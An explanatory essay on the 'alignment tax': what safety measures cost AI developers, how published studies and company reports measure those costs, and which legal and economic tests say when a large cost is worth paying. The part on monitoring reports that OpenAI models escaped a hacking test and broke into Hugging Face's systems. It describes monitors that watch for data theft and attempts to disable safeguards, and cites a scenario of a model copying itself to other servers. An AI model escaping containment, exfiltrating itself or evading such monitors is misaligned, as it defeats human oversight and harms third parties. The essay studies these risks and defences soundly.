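# When AI developers should accept large safety costs

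## What is an alignment tax, and who pays it?

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of building or releasing a safe AI system instead of a less safe one. The entry for the term on LessWrong, a forum that has long hosted discussion of AI safety, lists developer time, extra computation and lost performance among the costs, as well as money. A developer pays this tax whenever it adopts a costly safeguard (a safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model). The stakes are highest for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

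### Origin of the term

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term. The *alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists a February 2017 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the Alignment Forum carries as *aligning adds time*. The essay compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 percent, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would normally need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less. The extra time would go into longer tests, slower approval of changes, whole additional modules, and doing without quick solutions that a careless team could use. He argued mostly by analogy with other kinds of engineering, for example that rockets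 would be far cheaper if explosions were acceptable. Such analogies make it plausible that care takes longer, but they give much less support for the 50 percent figure.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the first recorded use of the phrase to a talk that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He used "alignment" narrowly, to mean that an AI system is trying to do what its users want. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on *ai alignment landscape*, Christiano's post about the talk, that the tax applied only to this part of the problem and not to the separate job of making a well-intentioned system more competent.

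Christiano saw two ways to respond to the tax, according to Shah's summary of the talk in his Alignment Newsletter. The first is to get the important actors to accept it, either by persuading them to care about alignment or by drawing up agreements that make it easier for them to accept it together. The second is to reduce the tax through technical research. Researchers can make methods that are already easy to align more capable, or they can work out how to align a whole class of capable methods, so that later improvements carry over to the aligned version. Christiano's own work took the latter approach.

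How much persuasion is necessary depends on the size of the tax, and LessWrong's entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one and needs no extra resources, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the developer can have only an unsafe system or a useless one, and alignment is impossible in practice. According to the entry, real cases probably fall somewhere in between.

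In an earlier essay, Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano tried to estimate where in that range the trouble starts. He compared the cost of a safe system with that of the cheapest system able to do the same task. He thought there was a good chance that society could handle a gap of 10 percent, but that it probably could not handle a tenfold one. If unsafe systems are ten times as productive, even a small pool of resources invested in them soon outgrows the rest. These are one researcher's guesses, but they explain why he treated the two responses as partial substitutes, since it takes less coordination to get developers to accept a smaller tax.

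### A narrow sense and a wide one

Machine-learning researchers have since given the term a narrower meaning, the general ability that a model loses in safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) puts it as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

Here θ_pre stands for the model's parameters before safety training, θ_safe for its parameters after it, and Φ for its score on D_eval, a set of general tests. If a model scored 80 before and 76 after, the tax would be four points. A negative tax would mean that safety training had raised the model's score. Jan Leike, who was leading alignment work at OpenAI when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, noted that such training sometimes raises scores on several standard tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning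 with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses too strong a definition when it describes the tax as an inevitable loss, which rules out a negative result.

A test score also leaves out most of what a company worries about. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts difficulty of implementation, because developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits the way they already train models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic analysis of the race to build very capable AI, treats the tax as extra computation and time that slow development. Deciding whether a developer should accept the tax requires the wide sense of the term, which has to include protection against theft and misuse, even though that has little to do with the model's own goals.

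### The kinds of cost

Leike sorted the costs into lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. Events in 2026 call for a longer list.

The most familiar alignment tax is lower performance. The first version of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, did worse than its untuned predecessor on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of the original training data back in.

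A developer can also recover lost performance by using more computation, and Leike suggested measuring the tax by this extra computation because computation has a price. Suppose the safer model matches the old one only if it produces two answers every time and keeps the better one. Computation per answer doubles, so the tax is 100 percent. In his second example, the model makes four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, which he counted as a 40 percent tax. The right figure is 30 percent, because the other nine-tenths of the tasks still need one attempt each, so the total is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.3 times the original computation.

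Refusing harmless requests is another form of alignment tax. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted, although Leike warned that the products differed in other ways too.

A developer that delays a model loses time in which it could have been selling the model or learning from it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027. Withholding a trained model can cost more, because the developer has already paid to train it and may never sell it. For example, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according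 to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Restrictions on internal deployment limit what a developer may do with a model inside the company, and customers never see the resulting burden. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Waiting somewhat slows research at a company that relies on its newest model to build the next one.

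Safety work also diverts staff and computing power. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that Anthropic reassigned more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects. The company gives up whatever those people would otherwise have built, and chips running safety tests are unavailable for training.

Security is the expense of preventing unauthorized access to models. Scripps News describes new computing systems at Anthropic to guard against theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model processes information. Compliance covers the testing, record-keeping and disclosure that a law or a company's own policy requires. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company's system cards, which it publishes to describe a new model's abilities and risks, take effort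 before release that could have gone toward gaining a commercial advantage.

One decision can fall into several of these categories. Anthropic used its delay to move staff and set up the more secure systems, so estimating the losses from the delay, the staff moves and the security separately and then adding them up could count some of the loss twice.

### One-off and recurring costs

Some costs are one-off, such as the research behind a new training method, while others recur with every model or every use. The difference matters a lot at scale. Leike observed that most of the cost of developing InstructGPT's training did not depend on the size of the model. But making two attempts at every answer costs more with each new customer.

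Many safeguards have both one-off and recurring costs. A secure computing system, for example, takes money to build and to run. Delay is harder to classify. OpenAI could align later models faster than GPT-3 because it reused data and code, so a cost that seemed likely to recur in full shrank. Leike doubted that this could continue. Once models take on tasks whose results people struggle to judge, the old methods stop working and the developer has to pay for new ones. Calling a cost "one-off" is therefore partly a prediction about how long the method will keep working, and that prediction may be wrong.

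### Private and social costs

Private costs and benefits fall on the developer, while social costs and benefits include those that fall on everyone else too. Either can be larger than the other. When a developer withholds a useful model, it loses revenue, and the people who would have used the model also lose something. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, counts the loss to users against excessive caution, writing that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". But if customers move to a rival with an equally good product, most of the developer's loss is the rival's gain, so the private cost is large and the social cost is small.

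Benefits are divided in the same way. David Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, argued that safety in the sense of avoiding human extinction is a common good, and that companies therefore lack the incentive to invest enough in it. A developer that lowers such a risk gets only a small part of the benefit but bears most of the cost. The developer's share of the benefit is larger for some safeguards. Protecting model weights spares the public whatever a thief might do with them, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, so a purely selfish firm would buy some security anyway.

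Private costs are hard to check from outside because outsiders can't see the revenue a company would have earned by choosing differently. Amodei has written that Anthropic several times gave up "revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission (a lead is the time by which one developer's best model is ahead of a rival's). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this claim in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but adds that at other times it does not.

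### Why the tax depends on the use

The size of an alignment tax can depend on how the model is used. A filter that blocks detailed questions about dangerous viruses seriously hinders a virologist but doesn't affect someone who uses the model to edit letters. InstructGPT did worse on some translation tests, yet most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to untuned models of similar size, because untuned models are not trained to help and are awkward to direct. For those customers the tax was negative, at least before counting any refusals.

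It also matters whether the model has to compete for buyers. Customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers, and Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market. He was much less concerned about taxes on models that a developer uses for safety research. If this research would cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model, a 1,000 percent tax would raise that to 11 percent. That is expensive but conceivable, whereas a product that cost eleven times as much to run as its rivals would find few buyers. This calculation no longer holds if the tax grows with each generation of models, because the penalties then compound. Leike also did not extend this tolerance to delays, because slow research still does harm if capabilities advance in the meantime.

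The difficult cases are those where the safety cost is large, affects a use that the company depends on, and does not affect its rivals. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called the company's six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A competitor that doesn't wait may take the customers, and the public may end up with the less safe model anyway. A developer in that position needs to know when it should accept a large safety cost that a rival may not.

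## How large are the safety costs that developers bear?

Published estimates of the alignment tax range from about 1 percent more computation to the loss of half a model's score on reasoning tests. Much of this spread arises because researchers compared their safe models with different baseline models or systems, so an estimate is of little use to a developer who doesn't know the baseline.

### Abilities lost in safety training

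Researchers first measured the safety tax as lost ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces this work to Askell and colleagues, who indicated in 2021 that aligned models may be weaker than untuned ones. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described a concrete case, InstructGPT.

In what *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* calls the first comprehensive study, Lin and colleagues then examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for the kinds of answer people prefer. Models trained this way lost some ability in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Model merging, which combines the parameters of two or more models into one, worked best of the remedies they tried, but a slight loss remained.

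Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, gave researchers a reason to measure the tax again. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model with about 32 billion parameters, on five passes through 1,000 safety examples, each pairing a harmful question with a suitable response.

They ran this training separately with two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, follows each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. SafeChain, by Jiang and colleagues, includes long reasoning before each response. They then tested accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24), doctoral-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). To measure safety, they put 1,000 harmful questions to each model and used a moderation model to classify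 the answers. The "harmful score" is the percentage classified as harmful.

| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
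| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy fell by 30.91 percentage points, leaving the model less accurate than it was before it was trained to reason. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by only 7.09 points. For each point taken off the harmful score, accuracy fell by about half a point with DirectRefusal and about a quarter of a point with SafeChain. Some of these differences rest on very few questions. SafeChain's ten-point loss on AIME24, for example, amounts to three problems out of 30. DirectRefusal's losses on the other two tests are far too large to be due to chance.

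The accuracy loss also varied between models built on the same base. Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output), by 1.01 points and that of the other, LIMO32B, by 8.08 points. SafeChain also failed to make LIMO32B safer, as its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5.

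Training took only ten minutes with DirectRefusal and about fifteen with SafeChain, on eight high-end Nvidia chips. Nearly all of the safety tax was lost accuracy, which recurs as the model is used.

### Why the results differ

Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable under their training procedure. However, Jiang and colleagues had reported that training on SafeChain could improve reasoning on some tests. The results may differ because Huang's team used only 1,000 harmful questions sampled from that dataset.

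The team conjectures that safety training reduces accuracy less when the examples resemble what the model would write anyway. SafeChain's text came from a larger DeepSeek reasoning model, and the distilled DeepSeek model lost the least accuracy when trained on it. But that model's harmful score also fell only from 50.7 to 42.1. Familiar examples may do less damage to accuracy, or they may change the model less overall, which would limit both the accuracy loss and the safety gain. A fair test would compare the accuracy of models that had reached the same level of safety.

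Later work tries to lower the tax by changing the data or the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* addresses how well the training data match the model. It also describes RPSA, a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training, and cites Zhang and colleagues, who got a better trade-off from safety examples with shorter reasoning. Their result seems to conflict with the heavy losses from DirectRefusal, whose reasoning is short. But DirectRefusal also repeats fixed reasoning, and the repetition may have done more harm than the brevity.

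*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) replaces most of the imitation of model answers with reinforcement learning. The model first learns to reason about safety from examples. The researchers then select moderately difficult training questions and reward the model on several verifiable criteria. They aim to make the model safer without reducing its general ability.

The size of the tax also depends on how it is defined. *SAVeR$^2$* counts a tax only when reasoning performance falls below that of the original model, so an improvement counts as zero. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses subtraction, which makes an improvement a negative tax. Suppose a model gains three points on one test and loses three on another. Subtraction gives an average tax of zero, but counting only the losses gives an average of 1.5 points. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could easily misjudge the method.

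The order of training probably matters most for a frontier developer. Huang's team completed the reasoning training first and then trained on safety data alone. They quote DeepSeek's report on R1, which describes a final stage that trains for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. A company that can train for all three has no reason to accept a 31-point loss. That loss is best read as the result of a crude method, and it is weak evidence of how much performance OpenAI or Anthropic loses to safety training.

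Huang's figures could also understate the tax, because neither accuracy on hard problems nor the harmful score counts refusals of harmless requests. One of the "harmful" questions the paper reproduces asks for a Spanish swear word, which many users would consider a fair question about language. A model that refused it would score as safer but be less useful.

### Filters around the model

A developer can avoid some of these losses by filtering the model's inputs and outputs instead of changing the model. Anthropic does this with its Constitutional Classifiers, which block content such as instructions for making chemical or biological weapons. The company trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. The classifiers are the best-documented example of a safety measure whose cost fell sharply.

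The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, increased computing costs by 23.7 percent, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 additional refusals per million queries. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

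Most of the computing cost came from running a second language model beside the main one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, acting as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This raises the cost of inference, the computation used to run a trained model, by about 25 percent. The researchers tested a cheaper substitute called a probe, a simple classifier that reads the calculations the main model already makes while processing a request. They also tried screening everything with a cheap filter and sending only suspicious cases to an expensive one. They calculated the cost of such a two-stage system as follows:

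$$C_{\text{total}} = C_1 + f \times C_2$$

The total cost of filtering is C₁ + f × C₂, where C₁ is the cost of the cheap filter, C₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the fraction of harmless requests that the cheap filter passes on to the expensive one. Suppose the cheap filter costs 0.1 percent as much as the main model and the expensive one costs the same as the main model. If 1 percent of harmless requests go to the expensive filter, the total is 0.1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.1 percent of the main model's cost. If 10 percent go there, it is 10.1 percent. The saving therefore depends mainly on how rarely the cheap filter raises a false alarm. The 0.1 percent is the researchers' illustrative value, since they kept the true costs confidential for commercial reasons.

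Anthropic's next system used the same principle. The company first replaced the separate filters for requests and answers with one that read the whole exchange. This more than halved successful jailbreaks by human testers but needed 50 percent more computation. Anthropic then added a probe to screen all traffic, so that the filter had to examine only suspicious exchanges. This one-off research effort cut the recurring increase in computing costs to about 1 percent, and the finished system refuses 0.05 percent of harmless queries.

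The old and new figures are hard to compare directly. Anthropic gives the 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0 and the 0.05 percent for a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A filter of fixed size adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a larger model, so a change in overhead can partly come from the change of model. The old refusal figure is an increase over an unguarded model, while the new one is the system's own refusal rate. Anthropic treats them as equivalent when it reports an 87 percent drop, which is reasonable if the 0.05 percent counts only refusals caused by the filters.

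Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) make a larger claim in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reporting that computing costs fell by a factor of 40. Their baseline is the expensive intermediate filter that read whole exchanges. Compared with the 2025 version, the overhead fell from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent, a factor of roughly 24. The two claims are consistent if the intermediate filter's 50 percent increase applied to the original overhead. That would have raised the overhead to about 35.6 percent, a fortieth of which is 0.9 percent.

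Lower costs would matter little if the filters had become easier to defeat. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, no single attack got detailed answers to all eight target questions. However, the filters cover a narrow set of dangers, and other safeguards may cost more, particularly those that have to follow what an AI system does over a long task.

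### Monitoring inside the company

OpenAI's experience suggests how much more computation that wider kind of monitoring can require. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then extended its monitoring of advanced models during training and evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that this monitoring adds computation equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference computation being monitored.

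The 20 percent overhead is measured relative to the computation used for the monitored inference. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described it less precisely, as an additional 20 percent burden on aspects of training. Inference is a large part of reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate attempts before training can reward them, but reinforcement learning also requires other computation. The monitoring system also doesn't cover everything OpenAI runs. If the monitored inference made up 30 percent of the company's computation, the overhead would be 6 percent of the total. OpenAI also says that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

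The design resembles Anthropic's, in that detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to systems that use more. But OpenAI's second stage does more than Anthropic's. Automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of, for example, data theft or attempts to disable safeguards. This extra work probably explains much of the gap between 20 percent and 1 percent, although the two companies' baselines also differ.

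Safety monitoring also takes work from staff. An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of a monitoring system that raises many false alarms would therefore go far beyond its computation, since each alarm takes up staff time and may interrupt a training run.

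*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised not to charge customers directly for the monitoring. OpenAI did not tell Constantin's publication how much the monitoring costs, but the promise means that the company bears the cost itself, at least at first.

The company also had to isolate its research systems from one another and from the internet, and it reviewed individual workloads before letting them resume. OpenAI writes that this work "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either. Outside experts told Fortune that investigating the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computation alone. That expense came from a safety failure rather than a safeguard, so a developer deciding whether to pay for better containment should count it as a possible saving.

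### Staff and computing power moved to safety

Companies sometimes describe their safety effort by the resources they assign to it. Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* recounts that in 2023 OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to a new "superalignment" team, assigned to work out how to align AI systems far more capable than people. That figure is a promised share of computing power for research, unrelated to the 2026 monitoring overhead, and it does not show how much the team received.

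Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, then announced the transfer of more than 100 additional employees. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. The second group includes some senior technical leaders, so salaries alone would understate the cost.

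Part of developers' safety work is ordinary computer security on a large scale. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing outside software with its own. It would probably have needed some of this security anyway, so counting all of it as an alignment tax would overstate the tax.

The staff numbers are also hard to turn into a share. Business Today puts the second group at "well over 100", but calculating a share would also require the size of the technical workforce and the length of the reassignment.

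Reorganisations can make a developer's safety work look smaller than it is. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reportedly disbanded the preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which relies on Financial Times reporting, adds that senior staff in other teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk. The total effort may have fallen, or much of it may have continued under other managers. A developer can also announce more spending on monitoring while it cuts safety staff elsewhere, so a single announcement is weak evidence about its total safety effort.

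### How far the figures can be trusted

The losses in academic experiments are the easiest to check. Huang's team used openly available models and published its datasets, so other researchers can repeat the work. But they can't readily tell how well the results apply to a frontier developer's private training methods.

Anthropic's classifier figures come from the company itself, but they are specific, and its researchers presented the system at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Outsiders can study the design but cannot reproduce a refusal rate measured on private customer traffic. OpenAI's 20 percent is weaker evidence because the company calls it a current estimate and gives no breakdown. The evidence for staff transfers consists of company statements that journalists repeated. The evidence on delayed models is even weaker, since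 Scripps News quotes Dario Amodei on "costly delays" but gives no amount.

Companies could let outsiders check more of their claims about safety costs. WPXI reported that Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff about the speed of the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. The same kind of access would let evaluators compare claims about safety spending with staff records and computing logs. It would also help them estimate how much progress a company loses by delaying, because a six-week delay loses more when research is moving faster.

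## What rule tells a developer that a large safety cost is worth paying?

A safety cost is worth paying when it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. Suppose that a safeguard costs C and cuts the probability of some harm by Δp, and that the harm would cause losses of L. On average the safeguard prevents losses of Δp × L, so society gains if

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

A developer that cared only about its own finances would count a smaller benefit, because much of the harm would fall on other people. If s is the share of L that the developer would bear, its own test is Δp × s × L > C. Rearranging the two tests gives each party's break-even point, the smallest cut in risk that justifies the cost:

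$$\Delta p_{\text{society}} = \frac{C}{L} \qquad\qquad \Delta p_{\text{developer}} = \frac{C}{sL}$$

If s is one tenth, the developer needs a cut in risk ten times as large as society does.

### An illustrative example

The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the three months to September 30 at $16.95 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would add 20 percent to this revenue, and the company held it back for six weeks to make it safer, the delay would cost 6 × 1.3 × 0.2, or about $1.56 billion. The example also assumes that the harm would amount to $300 billion. Only the revenue figure is real, and the rest are round numbers to show the arithmetic.

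Society breaks even if the delay cuts the probability of the harm by 0.52 percentage points (1.56 ÷ 300). A developer that would bear a tenth of the harm breaks even at 5.2 points (1.56 ÷ 30). A 2-point cut would prevent $6 billion of expected harm, but a purely selfish company would still release the model on time, because its share of that harm is only $0.6 billion and the delay costs $1.56 billion.

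These are percentage points of absolute risk, so a safeguard can't reduce the risk by more than its starting level. If the chance of the harm was 3 percent, even a perfect safeguard would reduce it by only 3 points, which is less than the developer's 5.2.

Lost revenue somewhat overstates the cost because the company also avoids the expense of serving the missing customers. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* reports a gross margin of 85 percent (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service). At that margin, the delay costs about $1.33 billion, and the break-even points fall to 0.44 and 4.4 points. Operating profit would be the wrong measure. Anthropic's operating expenses for the quarter, at $17.52 billion, exceeded its revenue, but most salaries and training costs continue during a delay, so the company still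 loses nearly all of the missing income.

Some of the revenue may only arrive later. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers a similar case. Oil that stays in the field while engineers work on a platform is not lost production, so the operator may count little more than the interest on the delayed income. Revenue from a bank that signs the same one-year contract six weeks late is delayed in a somewhat similar way. But a programmer who needed help in October won't buy twice as much in December, so a developer probably loses most of the revenue for good.

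The example's largest omission is probably the developer's lead over its rivals. If customers moved to a rival and the developer lost another 2 percent of its revenue over the following year, C would rise by about $1.36 billion and both break-even points would nearly double. The example also uses the same C for society and the developer, so it overstates society's break-even point if customers can switch to an equally good rival.

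### Why the developer's share is small

Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt outsiders. Customers can leave a company that harms them, so Trout expects developers to work hard to reduce "hallucinations", in which a model presents false claims as fact. Trout is much less confident that developers have enough incentive to prevent a model from copying itself to other servers during testing and committing major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims of those crimes aren't customers who can leave, so they would have to sue.

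Suing a developer is difficult. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that the developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous system would do. If a user had jailbroken the model, the developer could also argue that the user's act broke the chain of causation. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which is about AI legal services, adds that proving causation and fault is technically complex and expensive. Providers of these services also often limit their liability by contract. Such limits matter less in a catastrophe, because most victims would never have signed the contract.

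Even victims who win can't collect more than the developer has. A party is "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* cites the legal economist Steven Shavell's point that such a party ignores any possible liability beyond its assets.

Anthropic is rich by most standards, but a large enough harm would still exceed its assets. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's share prospectus on his blog, thezvi, it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That comes to less than half of a $300 billion harm. If A stands for the assets that victims could reach and q for the probability that they win in court, the developer's share is roughly

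$$s = q \times \frac{\min(L, A)}{L}$$

Suppose the victims have a one in four chance of winning and A is $131.7 billion. For a $300 billion harm, s is then 0.11, close to the one-tenth in the example. The table applies the same assumptions to the $1.56 billion delay and harms of different sizes.

| Size of the harm | Developer's share (s) | Society's break-even (points) | Developer's break-even (points) |
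|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.25 | 5.2 | 20.9 |
| $100 billion | 0.25 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| $300 billion | 0.11 | 0.52 | 4.8 |
| $3 trillion | 0.011 | 0.052 | 4.8 |

Once the harm exceeds the developer's assets, the developer's break-even point stops falling. A $3 trillion harm is ten times as bad for society as a $300 billion one, but a company bankrupted by either would lose the same amount. Liability therefore falls furthest short of the incentive society needs when the harm is worst. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to sue.

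The table may overstate what victims would receive, because other creditors would have claims on the same money. The National reports that Anthropic has commitments of about $895.4 billion, half of which it expects to incur before the end of 2030. Insurance would add little. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than a total of about $20 billion of commercial cover, and he expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Semafor reported that OpenAI had at most $300 million of insurance against emerging AI risks, and sources disputed even that figure.

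Trout nevertheless concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. Large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could absorb a $20 billion liability, the amount he used as a test. He also objects that the theory counts only a company's present assets, not its future profits or anything its leaders value besides money. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. In his view, the race for market share distorts their decisions at least as much as judgment-proofness does.

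His objection is a good one for harms of that size. Anthropic, which he thought might be unable to pay $20 billion in 2025, could now pay that from its cash. Inability to pay becomes a problem again at $300 billion, though the company's owners would still have a lot to lose. Some investors told Business Standard's sources that a fair valuation was $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, and a disaster could destroy much of that value even if no court awarded damages. The true s is therefore higher than liability alone would make it, and fines would raise it further.

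Trout also cites studies of environmental damage that found judgment-proofness strongly affects behaviour, and he reports that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. An insured company pays for its risk in advance through its premiums, which it can lower by taking more care. Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposed copying the nuclear industry by capping developers' liability well above what they could pay themselves and requiring them to insure up to the cap.

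### The Learned Hand test

American courts have a well-known version of society's test. *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947) concerned a barge, the Anna C, that was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour in January 1944 and later sank. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it without an attendant. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The owner was at fault because keeping someone aboard would have cost less than the expected loss, or B < PL in LSD.law's summary of the case.

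Hand's formula matches society's test if the precaution removes the whole risk. If it removes only part, its cost should be compared with Δp × L, because only the accidents it prevents should count in its favor. L covers the victims' losses as well as the owner's, so the formula in effect sets s at 1. On the example's figures, a developer would be negligent to skip the delay if it would have cut the risk by more than 0.52 points. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cautions that scholars disagree about whether this formula is really the test for negligence.

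### Gross disproportion

British safety law demands more. The courts decided, notably in Edwards v National Coal Board in 1949, that an employer may refuse a practicable precaution only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE has no fixed formula for "grossly", but its inspectors use rules of thumb. For risks to workers, the cost can be up to three times the benefit before it counts as disproportionate. For the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. With a disproportion factor of D, the break-even point becomes

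$$\Delta p = \frac{C}{D \times L}$$

HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At the official values for deaths and injuries (in 2003 prices), removing the risk entirely is worth £9,283. HSE thinks the spending limit is unlikely to be more than 10 times that value, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

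A factor of 10 would lower the break-even point for the illustrative delay to 0.052 points, or about 1 chance in 1,900. An economist could object that this means spending $10 to prevent $1 of expected harm, when the same money might prevent more harm elsewhere. The judges evidently thought that safety deserved extra weight. One passage that HSE quotes reads, "The greater the risk, no doubt, the less will be the weight" given to cost. AI developers also have a practical reason to use the factor. If a company bears a tenth of the harm, multiplying its own expected saving by ten gives society's break-even point. In that case, the factor corrects for a small s and adds no extra weight to safety.

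HSE also doesn't let employers use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid established good practice or to justify an intolerable risk. If lost production is a major reason for refusing a safety measure, the employer should show that the measure still wouldn't be justified if the work were done during a planned shutdown. Similarly, a developer could be asked whether it could do its safety work while it waits for new chips or finishes other preparations for release.

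### The 37 percent limit

Security economics seems to point the other way, towards a ceiling on spending. In 2002 Gordon and Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Let v be the probability of a breach with no spending and S(z) the probability after spending z. The company chooses z to minimise its total expected cost:

$$z + S(z) \times L$$

The best level of security spending is the point where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb found that, for the two families of S they studied, this level never exceeds 1/e (about 37 percent) of v × L, the expected loss without spending.

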